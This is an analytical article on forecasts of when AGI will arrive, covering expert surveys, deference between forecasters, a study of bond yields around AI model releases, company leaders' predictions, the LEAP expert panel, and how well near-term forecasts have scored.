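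The researchers' median was still four years beyond 2043, the end of Hinton's range, and individual answers remained as scattered as before, which suggests that researchers had not simply adopted his forecast. He may still have had a smaller influence. Two widely publicized open letters about AI safety also appeared between the surveys, and some respondents may have answered differently because famous scientists were worried. To separate the effect of those worries from the effect of the models, someone would have needed to survey researchers between GPT-4's release and Hinton's first interviews, or to ask them directly what had changed their minds.

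### Dates that depend on the wording

The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations in 2023 was the largest of several wording effects. AI Impacts asks about every date in two ways. Half of the respondents see fixed probabilities and supply the years, such as when the chance of high-level machine intelligence will reach 50%. The other half see fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supply the probabilities. In 2023 the median wait was 17 years based on the first group's answers and 34 years based on the second group's.

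That 17-year difference is larger than the fall between the surveys. But AI Impacts used both versions of the question in both years and gave them equal weight, so the effect should mostly cancel out between years. Even the longer of the two waits in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. The fall in respondents' answers was therefore real, although the date of 2047 depends heavily on how AI Impacts asked the question.

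Other analyses of the same survey give different dates. Treating "every task" and "every occupation" as two wordings of one question and combining the answers gives a median of 2073. AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the progress toward human-level performance their own field had made since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a steady rate gives a median of 19 more years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must also decide how to turn each person's few answers into a full probability curve and how to combine the curves.

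The answers about AI researchers are hard to reconcile with the combined forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. But that forecast gives a 50% chance that AI will be better than people at every task, including AI research, by 2047.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the predictions are often inconsistent and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. People without a settled view can give very different answers after a small change in wording, and presumably also after a year of exciting news. The predicted date for automating every occupation became 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3, and then 48 years earlier by 2023. Looking for an event that explains each of those changes would be a mistake.

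### Whose dates people use

There is some direct evidence on whom people rely on for AGI dates, but it comes from online forums, not the surveyed researchers. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quoted a date had worked it out themselves. He worried that people were treating each other's views as independent when they might all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

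Clarke then asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to name the three sources they deferred to most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and mccaffary, 2023) reports the answers of 91 people from October 2022. The most common answer was themselves, meaning they relied mainly on their own reasoning. The others named a wider variety of people than Clarke had expected, and they gave Metaculus less weight.

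This counts somewhat against his suspicion, but the survey probably understates deference, because people with their own views may have been keener to take part. It is also hard to say when a view becomes one's own. One reader admitted that the dates of Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo had heavily influenced what he thought was his own view, although he would have given their methods less weight if he were seeing them for the first time. In the notes to the survey's code in *AI timelines deference*, mccaffary also observes that some of the people named have highly correlated views and have written reports together.

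The survey took place months before Hinton's announcement, so it can't show how many people deferred to him. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the public debate as "dominated by a few powerful voices". They surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether those voices were representative. According to Grace, only 4% of the people they contacted replied, so their sample may not be representative.

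### One opinion counted several times

Suppose a reader gives AGI within ten years a 30% chance and then hears ten people say that it is close. If each statement is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 2, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to 99.8%. If nine of the ten are repeating the first, the odds only double, and the probability rises to 46%. A reader who mistakes the repeated statements for independent ones will therefore be too confident, even if nobody ignores their own evidence as people do in an information cascade.

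The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* and Futurism's article both quote Hinton's remark about 20 to 50 years, so together they report only one opinion. This kind of overlap is harder to spot when the sources look different. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* lists Cotra's median of 2036 among its individual predictions. Its section on models includes her model, with a median of 2040, and one by Tom Davidson that extends her framework. These three entries aren't independent forecasts, although Davidson's work added a good deal that was new.

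Hinton and Bengio gave matching ranges, but they are longtime colleagues who were reacting to the same models, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two strangers with different evidence. Even people who never speak to each other can make the same mistake if they have read the same papers.

A standard formula shows how much this matters when many people's estimates are averaged. If n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then

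effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about high-level machine intelligence. If the correlation between their errors was 0.1, their average was about as accurate as that of ten independent people. With a correlation of 0.01, it was about as accurate as that of 95. Nobody knows the correlation, but asking more researchers doesn't remove an error they all share. The narrow margin of error around 2047 describes how precisely AI Impacts measured the average opinion, and a larger sample would make it narrower even if that opinion were wrong by decades.

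As a remedy, Clarke proposes that people who quote a date say where they got it. One of his examples is admitting to simply deferring to Cotra "because she seems to have thought the most about it". A listener who hears that from five people can then count Cotra's forecast only once.

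## Crowd forecasts and bond yields around thirty model releases

The July 2026 version of a study by economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi compares AGI forecasts and long-term US interest rates before and after 30 dates on which a leading laboratory released a major AI model. They found that Metaculus' median date for AGI moved earlier around 17 of these releases and later around 13. Interest rates fell on average, mostly around the 17 releases where the AGI date moved earlier. By contrast, nobody surveyed AI researchers just before and just after Geoffrey Hinton's first interviews about AGI, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced them.

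### How an event study works

An event study estimates the effect of one type of news by comparing prices or forecasts before and after many examples of it. A single example is rarely enough, because other things happen at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Investors who changed their minds about the economy that month may well have done so because of the bank's collapse.

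Averaging over many releases helps because unrelated news should push interest rates up in some cases and down in others. If other news typically moves a rate by 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points) in the weeks around a release, and the release itself lowers it by 10, nobody could detect the effect of one release. Averaging over 30 separate periods reduces the movement from other news to about 30/√30, or 5.5 basis points, and a fall of 10 begins to be detectable.

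Researchers have to choose the events by a rule that doesn't depend on what happened next. If they include only announcements that preceded a big change in forecasts, they will conclude that announcements have a large effect, even if they have none. Andrews and Farboodi chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard. They included each major update to these laboratories' main models from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025.

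### How the AGI date moved

For each release, Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast on Barnett's harder Metaculus question 15 trading days before the release with the median 15 trading days after it, about six weeks later. They counted a shift to an earlier date as good news about the speed of AI progress and a shift to a later date as bad news.

| Period | Good news (date moved earlier) | Bad news (date moved later) |
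|---|---|---|
| November 2022–December 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 13 |

The median changed around every release, but the study reports only the direction of each change, not its size in months. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 13 would occur more than half the time, so this split is not evidence that a new model usually brings the AGI date forward.

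The September 2025 version of the study tested this more directly, using 15 releases from 2023 and 2024. The median date for "weakly general" AI moved earlier around the typical release, by more than chance would easily explain. The date for Barnett's harder question showed no clear change and, if anything, moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that forecasters may have learned something about weak AGI from these models but thought that full AGI needed more fundamental progress.

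Consistent forecasters should also move their dates later after some releases. GPT-5's release, for example, was good news about AI progress only if the model was better or arrived sooner than expected.

The good-news and bad-news labels are rough because they reflect everything that happened in those six weeks. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out on consecutive days in November 2025, so their periods are almost identical and nobody can tell which model moved the median. A release might also attract new forecasters, whose recent predictions carry extra weight on Metaculus.

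### Why economists look at bonds

Unlike Metaculus forecasters, bond investors risk money. The payments on a US Treasury bond are fixed, so its price depends mainly on how much investors value money in the future compared with money now. AI companies' share prices are harder to interpret, since they can rise on hopes of higher profits even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy.

A bond's yield is the annual return from buying the bond at today's price and holding it until it pays out. If a bond pays $100 in 20 years, a yield of 4.25% means it costs $43.50 today. If the yield falls by 10 basis points, to 4.15%, the price rises to $44.34. Falling yields therefore mean rising prices, although MIT Sloan's summary of the earlier version reported that bond prices fell.

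Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that expecting AGI should raise interest rates, whether people think it will go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer a higher return. A simplified version of the standard model gives

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction or limitless abundance + γ × expected growth

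Here γ describes how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. If γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 3% a year raises the interest rate by two percentage points.

Andrews and Farboodi instead found that Treasury yields fell around the average release, by more than ten basis points at some maturities. Yields stayed lower for the next six weeks, through the end of the longer of the two measurement periods. Yields on corporate bonds and inflation-adjusted Treasury bonds also fell. The falls around good-news releases were large and statistically significant, while those around bad-news releases were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

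### Checking for coincidence

With 30 release dates in 38 months, the measurement periods overlap a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Andrews and Farboodi treat the change in yields that day as the typical effect on the day of a release, plus the typical effect two days after one, plus everything else:

change in yield on day t = Σ α(t − release date) + other news

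The sum includes every release whose measurement period contains day t, and adding up the α values gives the total effect. This assumes that all releases in a group affect yields equally, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but ignoring the overlap would be worse.

They used a permutation test to check whether the falls might be a coincidence. They replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. If random dates rarely produce such a large change in yields, chance is a poor explanation. The test assumes that laboratories choose their release dates roughly at random within a year, but a laboratory might rush out a model because a rival has just released one.

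A time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the real pattern of releases, including the clusters, but matches it with bond yields from up to 199 trading days earlier or later. If yields fall just as much in these mismatched records, the falls around the real dates are little evidence that releases affect yields. This test assumes instead that yields behave much the same way throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of later data, so Andrews and Farboodi dropped the last eight release dates.

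Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held. The p-values are adjusted because Andrews and Farboodi tested many different bonds.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time shift, 15 days each side | Time shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
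| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for a fall within three weeks of a release is fairly strong, but the evidence that it lasts six weeks is weaker because more unrelated news can arrive in that time.

A significant result for one group and an insignificant result for another don't show that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi ranked the 30 releases by the change in the AGI date and by the change in yields, and compared the two rankings. Over the shorter period, yields tended to fall more when the AGI date moved further forward, with a correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds. Over the longer period, the correlation was only 0.15, which could easily be chance.

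The pattern held in several other checks. Leaving out any one release made little difference, although leaving out certain pairs or trios made the falls around good-news releases statistically insignificant. The falls in long-term yields remained significant when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. But they found no lasting unusual movement in Nvidia's share price or in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which is a little surprising if investors were substantially changing their views about AI.

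### Explanations for falling yields

Taken literally, the simple model gives implausible answers. Assuming that γ is 2, the average release would have reduced expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, it would have reduced the annual chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, so investors who started out expecting 2% would now expect about 0.5%.

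Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary long-term Treasury bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones, perhaps because investors expected lower long-run inflation. A lower chance of extinction or abundance can't fully explain the changes in bond prices, because either outcome would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their relative prices.

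AI might instead make the economy richer without helping buyers of safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. In this kind of model, the gains go mainly to shareholders. People who rely on wages may expect to earn less, so they save more and accept a lower return.

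The shareholders might also save most of what they gain. Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) describes an economy in which AI moves income toward wealthy people with high saving rates, which lowers interest rates over time. But he expects optimism about AI to raise real interest rates at first, while companies are investing heavily. This doesn't fit the bond data well, because yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities around good-news releases, whereas his account seems to imply they should have risen.

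In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron also question whether investors were becoming pessimistic about growth. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in the price of insurance against a US government default, which mostly moved no more than usual. Corporate yields also should have fallen less than Treasury yields if government debt alone had become safer, but they didn't.

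Fear of unemployment could also explain the fall in yields. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the asset manager PIMCO, suggests that households may save more if they think AI threatens their jobs. In the simple model, changes in uncertainty explain almost none of the fall. But the model treats the whole country as one household, so it measures uncertainty about total consumption and could miss widespread worry about individual jobs.

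None of these accounts easily explains why yields didn't rise around bad-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi offer a partial answer based on an older Metaculus question about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases, but also by 0.5 points around the 13 bad-news ones. Investors may have seen the bad-news releases as good news about AI's eventual abilities, even though the expected date for passing Barnett's particular tests moved later.

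This evidence is limited. The probability was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023, so it had little room to rise after that. Nearly all of the average increases come from releases in 2022 and 2023, and only two of the bad-news releases happened in those years.

### Open and closed models

All the laboratories in the main study keep the weights of their flagship models secret. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, started from an earlier version of that study and added models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and more of DeepSeek's models. His sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, ending with GPT-5. The table shows his estimates of how much Treasury yields changed, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it.

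| Maturity | Closed releases | Open releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 | −4.5 |
| 5 years | −19.8 | +11.6 |
| 10 years | −19.5 | +12.8 |
| 30 years | −17.6 | +12.8 |

When Björkegren combined the two groups, the average effect was close to zero. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some of his checks it was hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. The difference between the groups is more robust.

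Yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed releases, although the Metaculus AGI date moved in much the same way around both. That is odd if investors were mainly reacting to faster AI progress, since the technology is similar. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead a wider range of companies to invest in AI, which would increase borrowing and raise interest rates. Investors may also have different expectations about who will benefit. Or AI may not have caused the yield changes, and the release dates happened to coincide with other market movements.

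Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields based on whether the AGI date had moved earlier or later. Half of his releases were open, and their opposite effect may have hidden the pattern. Among closed models alone, his estimate has the same sign as the main study's result, but it is extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi expanded their own sample to 44 dates by adding Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell more around good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

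Bond yields are a poor substitute for a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Investors probably care about AI's effects on growth, wages and government finances, and yields combine expectations about those effects with expectations about the arrival date.

### What a test of individual statements would need

Even a clear effect of model releases would be weak evidence about the effect of a statement by someone like Hinton or Carmack. In most cases, a statement should move a careful forecaster less than a release does, because people can test a released model, whereas a bare statement gives them only the speaker's opinion.

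The date when news reaches people is also hard to determine. Yields began to fall 10–15 trading days before the average release. Some outsiders see models early, and METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public. But early access of about a week wouldn't explain a fall that begins two or three weeks ahead, so rumors or unrelated news may be responsible. News can also spread slowly. Nvidia's share price fell sharply a week after DeepSeek released R1, and commentators blamed the model.

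A good test of individual statements would need:

- every public AGI date from a list of people chosen in advance, including dates that hadn't changed or had moved later, with the time each became public;
- each speaker's previous date, using the same definition of AGI, to show how surprising the new one was;
- the individual forecasts behind the Metaculus median, to separate people who changed their minds from newcomers;
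- the dates of model releases and other major AI news.

The researcher could then check whether forecasters tended to move in the same direction as the speaker. Averaging all the changes would miss this, because shifts to earlier dates would cancel out shifts to later ones.

Researchers would struggle to find enough expert statements that didn't coincide with a model release. Hinton's CBS interview came within 15 trading days of GPT-4's release. In 2025, all but about ten trading days were within 15 trading days of at least one release in the study. Researchers could use much shorter periods, perhaps a week, but they would have to assume that forecasters react that quickly.

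Shorter periods would also reduce the number of statements needed. Suppose that the Metaculus median typically wanders by four months over six weeks, and that a statement moves it by an average of one month in the speaker's direction. A standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting the effect is

statements needed = (2.8 × typical wandering / average effect)²

This gives about 125 statements, which would take more than 14 years to collect if the six-week periods couldn't overlap. If the median moves randomly, it typically shifts by only about 1.6 months in a week, so 21 statements would be enough.

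## Company leaders' dates and an expert panel, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies mostly expected human-level AI within a few years, while an expert panel gave a median date of 2050. It is hard to isolate how one person's statement affects other people's forecasts, but readers can check whether the statement came true. On shorter-term questions with known answers, the leaders have so far done better than most other forecasters, although they have missed several dates.

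### What the leaders predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the panel. Most of the statements below come from the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Musk's October 2025 figure comes from Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), and Altman's 2026 date comes from a Ukrainian news report, ZN.UA's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*.

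| Statement | Prediction | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI smarter than "any single human" | "increasingly likely" by the end of 2025 |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | "~100%" by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI | "probably" in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
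| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AI with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have" | 5–10 years, "possibly the lower end of that" |
| Musk, October 2025 | AGI with xAI's Grok 5 model | 10% |
| Altman, 2026 | an AGI-level system inside OpenAI | possible by the end of 2026 |

The leaders are describing different things. Amodei's wording allows for some tasks that AI can't do, while Hassabis's doesn't, which may explain part of the gap between their dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI by 2027 to match "Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines", which sounds harder than what Amodei described in January. Altman's January statement includes no definition.

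It isn't always clear whether a leader has changed his mind. Altman's date seems to have moved about two years earlier, but he first predicted that AGI would probably arrive and later that an internal system might. On 6 December 2026 he said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date, so nobody will be able to score this prediction.

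Musk seems to have become less confident that AGI will arrive soon. In December 2024 he thought AI would probably be smarter than any person within 13 months. Ten months later he gave a 10% chance that a forthcoming model would be AGI. Amodei also moved his predicted date later during 2025, according to FutureSearch's record of named forecasters.

### Incentives, selection and private information

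A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that company heads are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines because they compete for investment. He compared listening to them with listening to tobacco executives about whether tobacco is safe. An early date can also distract from bad news. ZN.UA notes that Altman gave his end-of-2026 date while OpenAI was dealing with executive departures, security problems and the loss of its lead.

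Some of the leaders' statements about powerful AI do not help their businesses. In the December podcast, Altman said governments would need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and how far and how fast it improves itself. Such limits would restrict OpenAI, although warning that a product may be too powerful also helps to promote it.

Leaders could be biased toward early dates even if they are all honest, because people who think AGI is 50 years away rarely start companies to build it. Suppose the true wait is 20 years and technologists' guesses are scattered around it, with about two-thirds between 10 and 40 years. If only the most optimistic tenth become founders, the typical founder will expect AGI in about six years.

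On the other hand, leaders see unreleased models and failed experiments that outsiders don't, and they know how much computing power their companies are about to use. This should make them better at predicting the next year, but it is a much weaker explanation for a gap of two decades, because outsiders soon learn the same things. Most of what Amodei had seen by January 2025 was probably public by spring 2026, and the expert panel still gave a median of 2050.

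### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and will run through 2028. Each month it surveys AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. *Introducing LEAP* divides the experts into four groups:

- 76 computer scientists, of whom 41 are professors;
- 76 people from the AI industry, of whom 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia;
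- 68 economists, of whom 54 are professors;
- 119 people who work on AI policy.

The four groups gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 7.8% were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This is only weak evidence that inside knowledge doesn't lead to much earlier dates, because only about a quarter of the industry group works at a leading company, and few of those people can know as much as a chief executive.

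LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, unlike the AI Impacts surveys that found a 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests this may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

### A median of 2050, with a condition

LEAP's eighth survey, Wave 8, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that:

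- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this will happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

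So 2050 is not the year by which the typical expert thinks AGI is as likely as not. For someone who held both median views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 50% = 40%

The overall chance of AGI would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. By the same arithmetic, the overall chance is 20% by 2039, so the typical expert doesn't dismiss the possibility of AGI in the next 13 years.

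The definition also pushes the date later. AI has to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the one where progress is slowest. A panelist could expect AI to be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2032 and still answer 2050 because of a few slow occupations. The panel also has to recognize that AGI has arrived, so someone who expects AGI in 2040, and expects the other panelists to argue about it for five years, should answer 2045.

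Some of the gap between the leaders and the panel therefore comes from different definitions, but probably not most of it. Musk was almost certain that AI would exceed humanity's combined intelligence by 2030, a far higher standard than LEAP's.

### The repeated question was about impact

Wave 8 repeated a question from LEAP's first survey about how important AI will be in 2040, not when AGI will arrive. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for something comparable to the rise of humans.

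Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% gave a rating within one point of the one they had given nine months earlier. Another 15% raised their rating by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

One point is a big step on this scale, about the difference between electricity and agriculture, so a shift "within one point" can still be a real change of mind. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved up from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

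The results don't show whether the panel's AGI dates moved during those nine months. An expert whose date went from 2060 to 2050 might rate AI's impact in 2040 almost the same as before. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no earlier answers to the AGI question, despite the word "update" in its headline.

### Problems with the wording

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel's members would later say each description best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

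Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 23% for "rapid" because some panelists will disagree. Another expert might see a 20% chance of rapid progress and expect 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, which also gives 23%.

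The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in both the paper and the post, but it can't correct the answers, and some panelists may have based their probabilities on a misreading of the question. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, because in it AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours.

The AGI question in Wave 8 is better because it asks for the probability of a majority instead of the size of a vote. But a footnote to the results describes a different test, in which AI beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The difference could matter, because matching the best person in a field is much harder than matching someone at the 90th percentile. The main text is probably right, since it gives the criteria in full.

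### Forecasts that can already be scored

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well.

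Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores some of the same kinds of forecast. It covers the 421 forecasters in the table, who answered a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication, around the start of 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (421 forecasters) | $30.4 billion |
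| combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (421 forecasters) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | at least 33% |
| longest task completed with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

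Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, after joining LEAP, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. He had also predicted 97% for 2030, so AI came close to that score more than three years early. He now thinks he misunderstood how benchmark scores grow. Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who just adds two more points will fall far behind.

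The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's experts expected a score of 33% in the programming forecast only by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. According to a note in the paper, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump looks larger than it was.

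When LEAP's Wave 8 survey opened, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success would take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median forecasts of this time horizon for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

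The experts' longer-range answer, that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, is odd. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, but growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours sometime in 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half to three years. It seems most likely that many of them didn't compare the two answers, but they may have expected a sharp slowdown or doubted that METR could keep measuring such long tasks. Superforecasters gave 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

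AI moved faster in mathematics than most experts expected. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. LEAP's median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. If the LEAP experts' 60% is spread evenly over the years, it implies a chance of about 6% in the first year, so the result was surprising but not absurd. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

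Superforecasters' general skill does not seem to have helped them much with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people in 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

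Cautious forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that runs until 2030.

### The leaders' missed dates

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) finds that this hadn't happened by September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026, and it counts Amodei's and three others as misses. Musk predicted AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists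 obsolete by 2021. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

One success in five sounds much worse than "slightly too optimistic", partly because the two sources score predictions differently. AI Forecast Ledger marks a prediction wrong whether it misses its deadline by a month or by decades, while Todd considers how late it was. The site also selects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

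Todd's rule allows events to take up to three times as long as the leaders say. Nobody has shown that it works for longer forecasts, and a modest error over six months could become a very large one over ten years. Applied to the leaders' AGI dates, the rule would move Amodei's deadline from the end of 2027 to about the end of 2033, and Altman's from January 2029 to January 2037. Hassabis's range would end in 2055, later than LEAP's median.

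### From benchmarks to an AGI date

Todd's results are a reason to give the leaders' dates more weight than their incentives alone would suggest, and to suspect that LEAP's median is too late. Suppose a reader gives dates like Amodei's a 20% chance of being roughly right, and thinks the progress of 2025 and 2026 was three times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. The odds go from 20:80 to 60:80, and the probability rises to 43%.

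But the likelihood ratio may be much smaller than 3, because people with late AGI dates don't always expect slow benchmark progress. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median AGI date was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial disagreement between them is over how well benchmarks measure progress toward AGI, so someone like Erdil can predict every score correctly and still expect AGI to be decades away.

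In the survey of 421 forecasters, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate about 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the forecasters gave dates that were early by LEAP's standards, so the comparison includes few real skeptics. Still, it suggests that accuracy over one year is a poor guide to whose AGI date is right.

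The settled questions also overlap a great deal. The same acceleration in AI progress raised scores in mathematics and programming and probably helped revenue too, so these results are closer to one or two independent tests than to half a dozen. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look skilled in a fast period, so only a slow period would show whether the leaders can also predict slower progress.

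In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) raises a similar problem for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Researchers still need to find out how these systems' success declines on less traditional ones. Predicting AGI is an extreme case because there has been no previous arrival to practice on.

LEAP should provide a better test than Todd's 18 months, because the Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panel's most accurate members and see what they believe about other questions. LEAP will still be running when Amodei's deadline passes at the end of 2027.
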